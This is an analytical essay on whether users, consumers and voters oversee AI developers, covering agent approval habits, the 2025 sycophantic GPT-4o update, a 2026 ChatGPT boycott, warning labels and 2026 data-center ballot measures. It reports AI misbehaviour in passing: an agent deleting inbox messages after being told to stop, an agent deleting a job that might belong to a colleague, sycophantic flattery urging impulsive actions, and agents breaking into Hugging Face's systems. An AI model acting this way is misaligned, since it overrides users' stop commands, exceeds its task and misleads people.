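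Users who wait for something to go wrong before stepping in must be able to see the problem and still undo it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions taken by agents other companies had built on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so most mistakes leave some time for correction. But Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, and it still started deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent on the web were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But their attention also narrowed, and eight of them described often missing actions while switching between the agent's plan and the live screen.

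A user may also start supervising less without deciding to. *Looks Fine to Me* found this in a study of 12 people, who could describe paying less attention but often didn't recognise it as it happened. Yan found something similar among 35 people who could set rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the agent asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 67 percent of them and still reported feeling highly in control.

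Approval rates can't show which reading is right, since both predict that experienced users will approve more. Researchers could test this better by planting fake but realistic dangerous requests in consenting developers' own projects and counting how many the developers blocked, interrupted in time, or found and repaired afterwards. If experienced users are supervising differently, they should prevent or repair about as much serious harm as beginners do, while letting more trivial mistakes through. If they have stopped supervising, they should miss more of the serious harm too.

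Such a test should also vary what the user stands to lose. Rational apathy implies that people will start reading requests again when the stakes are high enough to justify the effort. If they don't, the better explanation is habit, which also dulls people's response to repeated security warnings. Anthropic's experiment can't distinguish these explanations because its testers had nothing of their own at stake and it counted only refusals. It does show that leaving approval requests on doesn't guarantee that anyone checks them, which counts against the more reassuring interpretation of the 97 percent figure.

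### Losses that fall on somebody else

A user who weighs the time it takes to read an agent's proposed action only against her own possible loss leaves out the damage it could do to things that belong to other people. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague.

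Suppose the user's agent has become more reliable, so that only one request in 10,000 is harmful. If a harmful request would cost her $500 and she has a 60 percent chance of catching it, reading each request is worth 3 cents to her and costs 10, so she stops. But if the same mistake would also expose her customers' records and cost them $5,000, reading is worth 33 cents to her and her customers combined. She would keep reading only if she cared about her customers' losses almost a quarter as much as her own. A faint concern for strangers was enough for the citizen considering a catastrophe, but it is not enough here because too few other people would benefit.

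Employers and customers can change this by holding the user responsible for what she approves, which adds some of their loss to her B. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31 percent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. They may worry about other people's property or about their own jobs.

Strangers who use the finished software have no such power over its developer. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on the code from their sessions. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when agents had written more than 99 percent of the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written it all. A scanner's warning doesn't mean that anyone has broken in, and developers may give agents different kinds of work from what they do themselves. Still, developers objected to the agent's output about as often in both kinds of session, so the extra flaws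 remained despite many objections. A developer soon notices a button that doesn't work, but a security flaw may never affect her, even if it lets a thief into her customers' accounts.

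## Consumer choice: the 2025 sycophantic ChatGPT update and the 2026 boycott

Unlike a voter, a dissatisfied AI user can get what she wants on her own, by switching to a chatbot she prefers. That improvement counts towards s in the monitoring test (pB + s > c), because she gets it even if her old developer never changes. If enough customers switch for their own benefit, a developer with a worse product loses business, even though none of them set out to oversee it.

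But this works only if she can tell which product is better, and only for faults that would have harmed her rather than someone else.

### What a buyer can judge

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods. A buyer can inspect a search good, such as clothes, before paying, but she learns the quality of an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. Darby and Karni added credence goods, whose quality she may never learn, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter noted in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011) that researchers have since used the term in two ways. It can mean that the buyer doesn't know what she needs but can see whether her problem has gone away, as with a car repair, or that she knows what she wants but can't tell whether she got it, as with dolphin-safe tuna.

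AI products have qualities of all these kinds. Before signing up, a user can check whether a chatbot has parental controls or lets her keep her conversations out of its training data. After a week, she will know whether it refuses harmless requests or makes mistakes in a subject she knows well. She will find it harder to judge whether its medical advice was sound or its code is secure, so these are credence qualities, like the car repair. Other qualities are more like the tuna: whether the company really deletes her conversations, how thoroughly it tested the model, and whether the model would help a stranger make a virus.

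Switching chatbots protects her from bad medical advice but not from the virus. If a careless developer's model helps someone start an epidemic, its rivals' customers catch the disease too. She gains only if the careless developer changes its conduct, and her chance of bringing that about is probably no better than a voter's.

A developer may lose money by investing in qualities that users can't see. Suppose two companies each charge $20 a month for a chatbot, and one spends an extra $2 per user on protecting data. Users would pay $5 more for the protection, but both companies promise it and users can't tell which one provides it, so both keep charging $20. The company that protects data earns $2 less per user, so it has a reason to stop. If it does, its users lose protection that was worth $5 to them and cost only $2 to provide. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) mention this in *The Data-Dollars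 Tradeoff* as a partial explanation for why people who say they value privacy still hand over their data.

### Liability, verification and reputation

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways to cheat the buyer of a credence good. A mechanic can do too little, do more than the car needs, or charge for work he didn't do. A company that sells an AI agent could similarly skip necessary checks on its work, bill for needless ones, or charge for an expensive model while running a cheap one. There is some evidence of such cheating in older markets. In a Swiss study, ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

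They argued that competition can keep sellers honest under certain conditions, one of which is that the buyer is protected by either liability or verification. Liability means the seller must solve her problem, and verification means she can see what work he did, even if she can't tell whether she needed it.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) shows how this works with a market game. A customer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability. A cheap repair costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. The customer gains 10 if the repair works. If she has no protection, a selfish seller always does the cheap repair, and competition pushes its price down to 3. The repair fails half the time, so she gains 2 on average after paying.

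Under liability, sellers charge 5 whatever the problem. Their costs average 4, so they make an average profit of 1, and the customer gains 5. With verification, competing sellers charge 3 for the cheap repair and 7 for the expensive one. They make a profit of 1 on either, so they have no reason to recommend the wrong one, and the customer again gains 5 on average.

In theory, every customer should approach a seller in all three cases. When Erlei had people play the game, only about 65 percent of customers approached a human seller without protection. Verification didn't raise the figure, but liability raised it to about 80 percent. Erlei then replaced the sellers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and told it to earn as much as possible for its owner. Only 44 to 50 percent of customers approached a seller without protection. In the basic version, the players earned 37 percent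 of the available income when customers had no protection, 39 percent with verification and 84 percent with liability. Newer models may behave differently, but liability would still matter if customers distrust them.

In the game, liability was automatic because the seller could not leave a problem unsolved. A real customer has to notice the harm and trace it to the product. She could probably do this if an agent deleted her files, but not if a chatbot's poor advice contributed to her divorce.

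Reputation has a similar weakness. Erlei cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved the service customers received, but letting customers diagnose the problem themselves did not. Ratings help when customers can at least see whether a repair worked. They are little help in judging whether a company deletes old conversations, because reviewers know no more about this than their readers do. Ratings can also do harm if customers like the fault.

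### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that was strikingly sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

User ratings were partly responsible for the flattery. In one stage of training, OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them on several measures, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked useful alone, but together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

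OpenAI then had several chances to notice the problem. Its automated tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked with the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

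The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that the model had become sycophantic, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This is a good case for the view that public attention takes little effort and is effective. Posting a screenshot of a chatbot praising a terrible idea takes a minute and is fun, so s exceeded c for many people even if they expected no result. Each complaint had a small chance of mattering, but about 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them could see the same fault within days. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so users noticed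 it without prompting.

However, OpenAI could fix the problem cheaply, since it still had the old version and gained little from defending the new one. A fault that was profitable or expensive to fix would be a harder test of whether complaints work.

Users both approved of the update and complained about it. OpenAI's first statement blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which suggests that users enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after a week. The people who approved and the people who complained may also have been different users. If 95 percent of 500 million users slightly preferred the new version and 5 percent hated it, the average rating could rise even though 25 million people had a reason to complain. A thumbs-down counts the same whether the user is mildly disappointed or alarmed, while someone who writes an angry post probably feels strongly.

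### Flattery that nobody complains about

Milder flattery may not provoke complaints. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other members had voted that the writer of each selected post was in the wrong, but the models' answers contradicted that verdict in 51 percent of cases.

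The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a flattering or a more critical AI response. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both, people rated the flattering responses about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right. In the second experiment, those who chatted with the flattering version were 10 percent less willing to make amends.

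This is worse for a buyer than an ordinary credence good, because using the product makes her prefer the version that gives her worse advice. With an ordinary one, she can't judge the quality, but her choice isn't biased towards the worse product. Some of the harm also falls on the friend or relative who doesn't get an apology and has no say in which chatbot she uses.

These results are consistent with the revolt against GPT-4o. The researchers checked that their flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did, so participants were approving of a normal amount of flattery, and the update went well beyond that. Participants also gave their ratings after a single conversation. Some might have tired of the flattery later, or not used the model again despite saying they would. Still, developers who want customers to come back have little reason to make their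 models more critical.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. Customers can't see whether it keeps this promise, so the promise is a credence good as well.

### The boycott of 2026

In late February 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT because OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon, which was then in a contract dispute with Anthropic. The market research company Sensor Tower reported that ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295 percent in a day, and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, reached the top of Apple's US App Store. The organisers claimed 2.5 million pledges.

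These figures show that many people acted, but not what share of users switched. A 295 percent rise in deletions means almost four times the usual number, and the usual number may be small. Suppose 100 million people have an app and 100,000 of them delete it on a normal day. On the day of the jump, 395,000 delete it, and 99.6 percent still have it. Some of those who delete it may keep using the website or reinstall the app later. An App Store ranking mostly reflects recent downloads, so an app that most people already have can rank below one with far fewer users. The 2.5 million pledges equal half of 1 percent of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI had reported ten months earlier.

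Surveys give a better idea of how many people used each product. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, worked with the polling company Ipsos to ask American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. The share who had used Claude rose from 3.0 percent in early March to 4.4 percent in mid-March, and was 4.3 percent in early April. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so a rise of 1.3 percentage points would be about 3.5 million people, a large gain for Claude.

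The true rise could be larger or smaller, since only about 50 to 90 people in each survey used Claude. The 90 percent confidence intervals for the two March surveys, 2.4 to 3.6 percent and 3.7 to 5.2 percent, do not quite overlap, but the April interval overlaps with both. Epoch found a statistically significant upward trend for Claude and for no other service, but the trend is no longer significant after correcting for testing ten services at once. The first survey also took place after the boycott had begun, so its 3.0 percent may already include some people who had switched. Nobody asked respondents why they used Claude, so some of the rise may have had nothing to do with the Pentagon.

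It is less clear that ChatGPT lost users. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at the University of Maryland, said in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" in the immediate aftermath while Anthropic's "went way up". He thought the publicity had drawn new people to AI assistants in general. These remarks were not findings of his study, which used mobile app data from May 2023 to December 2025, before the boycott.

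The study does suggest another way both statements could be true. ChatGPT had about 79 percent of the market and Claude less than 1 percent. If one in a hundred ChatGPT users had moved to Claude, Claude's user base would have at least nearly doubled, and OpenAI might barely have noticed. But OpenAI could have suffered a real loss even if its total stayed flat, if it would otherwise have kept growing.

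McCarthy noted that OpenAI has hundreds of millions of free users and earns very little from them. When one leaves, OpenAI loses hardly any money and no longer has to pay for the computing power that person used. So even a large boycott might put little financial pressure on the company unless subscribers joined it.

The boycott is also weak evidence that customers monitor safety. OpenAI's deal was public, so people could form an opinion of it, as they could of a search good, without using either chatbot or reading a test result. They may have had good reasons to object, and a company's choice of customers may reflect its values. But people couldn't tell from the deal whether ChatGPT was more likely than Claude to leak data or help somebody make a weapon. Leaving in protest takes little effort and is satisfying in itself, which makes s high. A difference in how carefully two companies test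 their models would probably have led far fewer people to leave, even if it mattered more.

### Giving customers more information

The simplest remedy for a credence good is to tell buyers what they can't see for themselves. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. One group saw no label, a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, and a third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth group saw that warning and also read that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

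The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, but didn't reliably make them less sure they had been right or more willing to make amends. The results don't rule out a small effect on how right people felt. A warning that lowers people's opinion of an adviser may still do little to stop them following the advice.

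For disciplining developers, though, it matters more that people who saw either warning were less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. The effect was small. With the simpler warning, the average person was about as willing to return as someone at the 44th percentile of those who saw no label. But the effect works against the advantage flattery gives a developer, so a label could improve the market a little even if it failed to protect the person reading it.

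Telling people a chatbot's purpose seems to reduce its influence more than telling them it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label saying the chatbot was an AI, it rose by 13.1 points, which was not a meaningful difference. This is unsurprising, since at least 98 percent of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. When the researchers also revealed the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade the user and conceal that goal, support rose by only 6.3 points.

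Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The experiment suggests that most chatbot users will learn nothing new from this rule. A rule requiring companies to disclose a chatbot's purpose might work better, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warned that a company could describe that purpose misleadingly and that people might grow used to the notices. Anyone who wanted to check the company's description would face the original problem of being unable to observe the quality in question.

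Erlei's market game shows what honest disclosure might achieve. In a later version, human sellers could hand their decisions to an AI model and choose its goal, such as earning the most for the seller or the most for seller and customer together. When customers couldn't see these goals and had no other protection, 53 percent of sellers chose an AI working only for the seller. When customers could see the goals, 11 percent did, and the players earned 74 percent of the available income instead of 52 percent. Customers could act on this information by switching to a competing seller whose AI had a better goal. But they also knew that the stated goal was the real one, because the experimenter controlled the model.

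A tool that checks each response for the user reduces c almost to nothing. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that sends each exchange with a chatbot to a second AI model, by default from a different company. The second model checks for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery, overconfidence and invented facts, and marks any it finds below the response. The researchers gave the extension to 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this didn't necessarily lead to a discernible change in behaviour. With 45 people, the study could easily have missed a small change. Still, if time were the only thing that stopped people from checking, the extension should have had a larger effect.

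People may nevertheless pay for information that protects them from a loss. Erlei and colleagues offered 610 participants an AI shopping assistant that increased their earnings but needed their personal data. In most versions of the experiment, the data might leak to a seller, who would use it to offer them worse terms. Participants later said how much they would pay for a label that prevented a leak in a second round. For someone who cares only about the money, a label that prevents a 30 percent chance of losing 10 coins is worth 3 coins. On average, participants bid more than the label was worth by this standard.

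Their choices also depended on whether they knew how likely a leak was. When they knew the chance was 30 percent, about half used the assistant, whether the danger was a data leak or an ordinary surcharge that cost the same. When they knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 percent, fewer accepted the risk of a leak than the risk of a surcharge. Such wary customers may avoid careful and careless companies alike, so a careful company has a reason to pay someone trustworthy to vouch for it.

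The experiment was a favourable setting for such a label, though, because the label worked perfectly and protected participants' own money, and the researchers had just drawn participants' attention to the danger. In earlier field experiments, many shoppers would not pay even a modest premium for privacy. Real labels are also less reliable. Researchers have found that the privacy labels in Apple's App Store, which are modelled on food nutrition labels, sometimes differ from what the apps' policies allow.

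### Whether a safety rating would help

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts gives the leading developers letter grades. This is delegated monitoring, and the grades take seconds to understand.

It is hard to know whether any customers have switched because of the grades. Someone who downloads a chatbot from an app store doesn't visit a nonprofit's website first, so she may never hear of the Index. News coverage could bring her the grades as free information, but a C is less memorable than a deal with the Pentagon. If Apple and Google agreed to show the grades next to the download button, customers would see them before downloading.

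A customer who saw the grades might still not care. The Index covers, for example, how well a company has prepared for catastrophic risks, and switching to a company with a better grade would not protect her from a catastrophe that another company caused. The grades are therefore less useful to her than the privacy label was to Erlei's participants. They give her a reason to switch only if she cares about other people and thinks losing customers might change a developer's conduct.

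A consumer need not care very much about strangers for switching to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a citizen gave strangers one-thousandth of the weight she gave herself, and a 1-point cut in the risk of catastrophe was worth about $44 billion to her. If switching to the safer developer had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing that cut, it would be worth $44. Suppose switching takes half an hour, and she values her time at $45 an hour. The half hour is then worth $22.50, so she should switch if she knows which developer is safer. But if she has only a 60 percent chance of picking the right one, and a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, switching is worth $8.80 and she should not switch. A rating that raised her chance to 80 percent would make switching worth $26.40, slightly more than her time. A rating may not help her that much, since the panel relies largely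 on what developers publish or choose to tell it.

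## Voters and AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

When Gallup asked Americans in October 2026 to name the country's most important problem, 1 percent said the advancement of computers or technology. In the midterm elections on 3 November, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, as Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. (Data centers are the buildings full of computers on which developers train and run their models.)

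Voters, unlike customers, could in principle get inspectors into AI developers, because a legislature can order a developer to admit them. Legislators are more likely to do so if they expect voters to reward them, and the results of the two polls seem to conflict on whether voters would.

### Open and prompted questions

People answer Gallup's question in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. People can name more than one problem, but the May 2026 answers in Gallup (2026) add up to 133 percent, so most people named just one. In October, 26 percent named the government or poor leadership and 17 percent named the cost of living. Less than half a percent named technology each month from May to July, and 1 percent did from August to October. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people a month, so 1 percent is about ten people, and the rise could easily be chance.

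The sorting probably undercounts concern about AI. Someone who blames a data center for their electricity bill may answer "the cost of living", and someone who expects a chatbot to take their job may answer "unemployment". The share of people with AI in mind is therefore likely above 1 percent, though the data can't show by how much.

The exit poll named the subject and asked voters how much it had mattered to them. Voters could call every issue a major factor, and many came close to doing so. Roughly nine in ten said government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). The 56 percent for AI and data centers looks much less impressive beside those figures.

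The question also combined two subjects, so a voter who dreads the noise of a planned data center and a voter who fears extinction from AI would give the same answer. News organisations described the result differently. Free Press Journal wrote of "AI and data centers", CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) wrote of "AI data centers", and Nazzaro and Frazin mentioned only data centers. None of them gives a figure for concern about AI models alone.

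Another question in the exit poll made voters choose the most important issue facing the country from six options, but AI wasn't one of them. The economy came first with 39 percent and the state of democracy second with 33 percent, according to NBC figures in *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Immigration, health care, foreign policy and crime shared the rest.

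A Marquette University poll of Wisconsin voters is more useful because it measured both their opinions and how important they considered each issue. Voters strongly opposed data centers but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The national polls are probably best read the same way. Most voters have an opinion about data centers, and the issue matters a good deal to a sizeable minority, but few would rank technology first.

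Data from other countries provide little evidence about public concern over AI. Gallup asked people in 107 countries a similar question, and Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) lists the economy, work, governance and safety as their main concerns. The United States was one of only nine countries where politics came first, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Gallup sorted the answers into 12 broad categories, which could easily hide a small number of answers about AI, and it finished the interviews in October 2025, before most of the American fight over data centers.

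### One survey under several names

NBC and CNN both reported the 23 and 33 percent figures from the same poll. The research company SSRS conducts it for a group of news organisations, which Associated Press' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* lists as AP, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and MS Now. The plan for 2026 was to interview about 75,000 voters by phone and online before the polls closed and another 25,000 in person at polling places in 15 states. With a sample that large, chance has little effect on the results, but any flaw in the wording of a question affects all seven organisations' reports.

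Networks can still publish slightly different numbers from the same exit poll. SSRS adjusts the survey to match the final vote count (Agiesta, 2025, *What to know about exit polls and how they've changed*), so the percentages change as officials count ballots. In early CNN figures reported in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), 32 percent of voters named democracy as the top issue and 38 percent approved of President Trump. NBC's later figures were 33 and 37 percent.

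NBC and CNN also gave different figures for how many voters think AI will harm society. Both used the same survey, so the figures probably differ because one network published later or grouped the answers differently. CBS, which also used that survey, said only that most voters expect AI to do more harm than good.

### Forty votes out of 41

Local ballot measures on data centers are better evidence than any of these polls, because people had to act. In April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five, in four states. By November there were 41 in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters chose new limits in 40 of the 41. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, including data centers.

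Other totals appeared in the press. On election night, the tracker Data Centers on the Ballot listed 33 restrictive measures as passed or leading and about a dozen as uncounted. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cited a consulting firm that counted 44 approvals. The tracker's figures add up to about 45, which matches the firm's 44 plus Harwood, so both probably included a few measures that other counts left out. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cited Ballotpedia's count of at least 50 measures for the whole of 2026. Voters had decided 47 by 4 November, and 46 of those results favoured limits.

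All these counts show near-unanimity, but "limits" covers a wide range of measures. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) has a misleading title, since the article reports at least six outright bans. The most common approach, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Other measures required public hearings or a local vote before construction, and some were only advisory. A measure in Maine paused construction for 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse the ban.

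### What a neighbour stands to lose

In these votes, ordinary people with busy lives opposed some of the richest companies in the world and won almost everywhere. A campaign group cited in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) said the industry and its allies outspent them by about 100 to 1. The results may seem to refute rational apathy.

But the monitoring test (pB + s > c) predicts much of this. Suppose a homeowner expects a planned data center to cost her $10,000 through noise, higher bills and a lower house price. Her town has 5,000 voters, and she thinks the vote on a limit might be close. On Barnett's estimate, her chance of breaking a tie is at least about 1 in 5,000, so her vote is worth at least about $2 to her. She is already at the polling place to vote for Congress, so the extra question takes her about a minute, which is worth 75 cents at $45 an hour.

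Both p and B are unusually high here. Her chance of being decisive is 12,000 times the 1-in-60-million average for a presidential election, and her loss is large. She can easily foresee that loss because she can see the site from her window and read the plans. She can also get information with little effort, since her neighbours are talking about the same thing. The risks of an AI model have almost none of these features.

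The example overstates the role of self-interest in one respect. Across all the measures, 77 percent of voters rejected data centers, as did nearly 80 percent in Joliet, Illinois. If voters expected such a large margin, they knew a tie was almost impossible, so pB, their expected gain from voting, was close to zero. They may have voted simply because it took a minute and they enjoyed saying no, in which case s explains the vote better than pB does.

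Organising a measure is harder to justify than voting on one. Citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the measures, and somebody had to write the text and collect signatures. Suppose this takes 80 hours, worth $3,600. The same homeowner would need a 36 percent chance of stopping the project to justify doing all the work herself. If three neighbours share it equally, each gives time worth $1,200 and needs only a 12 percent chance that her own share makes the difference. They will also notice if one of them stops turning up, which Olson thought allowed small groups to act. Once one town has written a measure, the next can copy the wording, which may help explain how the number of measures rose from five to 41 in seven months.

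The town also gets what it wants without changing how any AI developer behaves. If the company builds somewhere else, the noise goes with it. Analysts expect some projects to move to other states, and many state laws protect projects that already have approval. National Law Review suggests that limits on new construction could raise the rents that existing data centers charge. A town can't keep out an AI model's risks this way, because they don't depend on where the computers are.

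Voting returns could show how much of the opposition to data centers was self-interested. If voters were mostly worried about noise and house prices, support for limits should be highest near the proposed sites and fall with distance. If people on the far side of a city voted the same way as those next door, concern for others or the satisfaction of protesting probably mattered more. Shared water and electricity systems would make this comparison less reliable, because a data center can affect everyone they serve.

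### Reasons for opposing data centers

Opposition to data centers grew quickly in the year before the election. In September 2025, a poll by the climate news site Heatmap found the public evenly split, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By August 2026, Heatmap found 75 percent opposed to data centers in their communities. The exit poll found 76 percent opposed, including majorities in urban, suburban and rural areas of the states CBS examined. Most of these people were presumably thinking of a hypothetical data center, since few would have had one built or proposed nearby.

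In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, reported in The Conversation (2026), 65 percent opposed a data center in their community, including 52 percent of Republicans. When asked to explain their views in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 13 percent distrust of AI or the industry, and 10 percent utility costs.

Worse quality of life and higher utility costs are private losses, like those the homeowner faces. Environmental concerns are harder to classify. One person feared for the region's water supply, which is close to self-interest, while others may have meant the climate, which one town's decision barely affects. The low figure for utility costs is surprising, given how often campaigners brought up electricity bills. People may have repeated what they had heard about bills when a pollster or canvasser raised the subject,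 but thought first of water or noise when unprompted.

The 13 percent who mentioned distrust of AI are the group most relevant to AI oversight, and the group is small. The article doesn't make clear whether the percentages refer to all 1,000 people or only to the 650 or so who were opposed. If they refer only to opponents, about 85 people mentioned distrust of AI, or 8.5 percent of the sample. One of them wanted AI "better regulated" and proven safe before wide use. Others may have been thinking of jobs or billionaires.

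Distrust of AI might still matter to more people than the number who mentioned it. In the exit poll, voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed data centers in their communities, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. Nazzaro and Frazin described data centers as one of the only tangible representations of AI development. People who distrust AI have almost no influence over a developer in San Francisco but some over a local building site, so they may vote against a data center as a substitute for opposing the developer. General pessimism about technology could also explain both answers, even if neither caused the other.

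### Whether it changed who won

Democrats won control of Congress, and some of their winning candidates had campaigned hard against data centers. Democrats who ran partly on halting data center construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. In the August survey, 48 percent of people who opposed data centers planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. Opposition to data centers was still associated with Democratic support after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

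That doesn't show that data centers moved votes. People often adopt the positions of candidates they already like, and Democratic candidates spent the year attacking data centers. CBS News (2026) attributed the result to the economy, inflation and Trump, and did not mention AI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology policy group called Chamber of Progress and has reason to play the issue down, dismissed talk of an AI election as "wish-casting". The campaigners who claimed a great victory had reason to play up the issue's importance.

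However, a few voters switching can decide a close race. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, whose advertisements called his opponent "the face of data centers", won his Senate seat by 50 percent to 45.1. That margin would disappear if about 2.5 percent of voters had chosen his opponent instead. If 23 percent of Ohio voters called the issue crucial, the same share as nationally, just over one in ten of them would have had to switch to Brown because of it to produce his margin. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

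Politicians seem to have believed the issue was politically dangerous. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centers, but he still lost. So voters can influence a politician before an election if he thinks enough of them care.

But somebody has to check whether Abbott keeps his word. After his announcement, the advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down its automatic system. Few voters would have discovered those permits for themselves. A promise to make AI developers test their models properly would be even harder to check.

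### Votes on the models themselves

There is very little evidence that voters acted on oversight of AI models. The 41 measures dealt with land, power, water and local consent, which are matters a town controls. None of the reported provisions regulated how developers test models or when they release them. Some candidates campaigned on laws for AI developers, but heavy spending in their races makes it hard to tell what voters thought of those laws. Candidates also have positions on taxes, immigration and abortion, so even a clear win is weak evidence of voters' views on any one issue.

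People may not ask for such oversight partly because they don't know what needs overseeing. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short scenarios about a made-up chatbot, based on real incidents. Participants widely recognised failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that begin with a developer's decisions about design and release, such as how it collects and uses data. Many wanted government and industry to deal with AI's risks, but a voter who doesn't know that a company can release a model after weak testing is unlikely to ask a candidate about it.

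Watchful citizens of the kind Schudson described acted quickly and in large numbers on data centers, where each building had a known address and the council meeting had a date. They have no such place or date to act on when a developer decides to shorten its safety tests.

A statewide vote on whether developers must admit outside inspectors would be a much better test of rational apathy, because no voter would personally stand to lose $10,000 and each would have only a tiny chance of deciding the result. If people still signed the petition, gave money and learned what the inspectors would do, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Voting yes alone would be consistent with it, since marking a ballot they already have takes almost no effort.

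## Two AI scandals of 2026 and how long attention lasted

A vote on a data center takes place on a fixed date, and the result stands even if everyone loses interest the next day. But legislators and regulators usually need months to respond to a scandal, and by then the public may be thinking about something else.

Around January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By December, the European Union had banned AI tools that make sexualised images like these, but the Hugging Face breach had led mainly to letters, proposals and voluntary promises.

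### Downs's five stages

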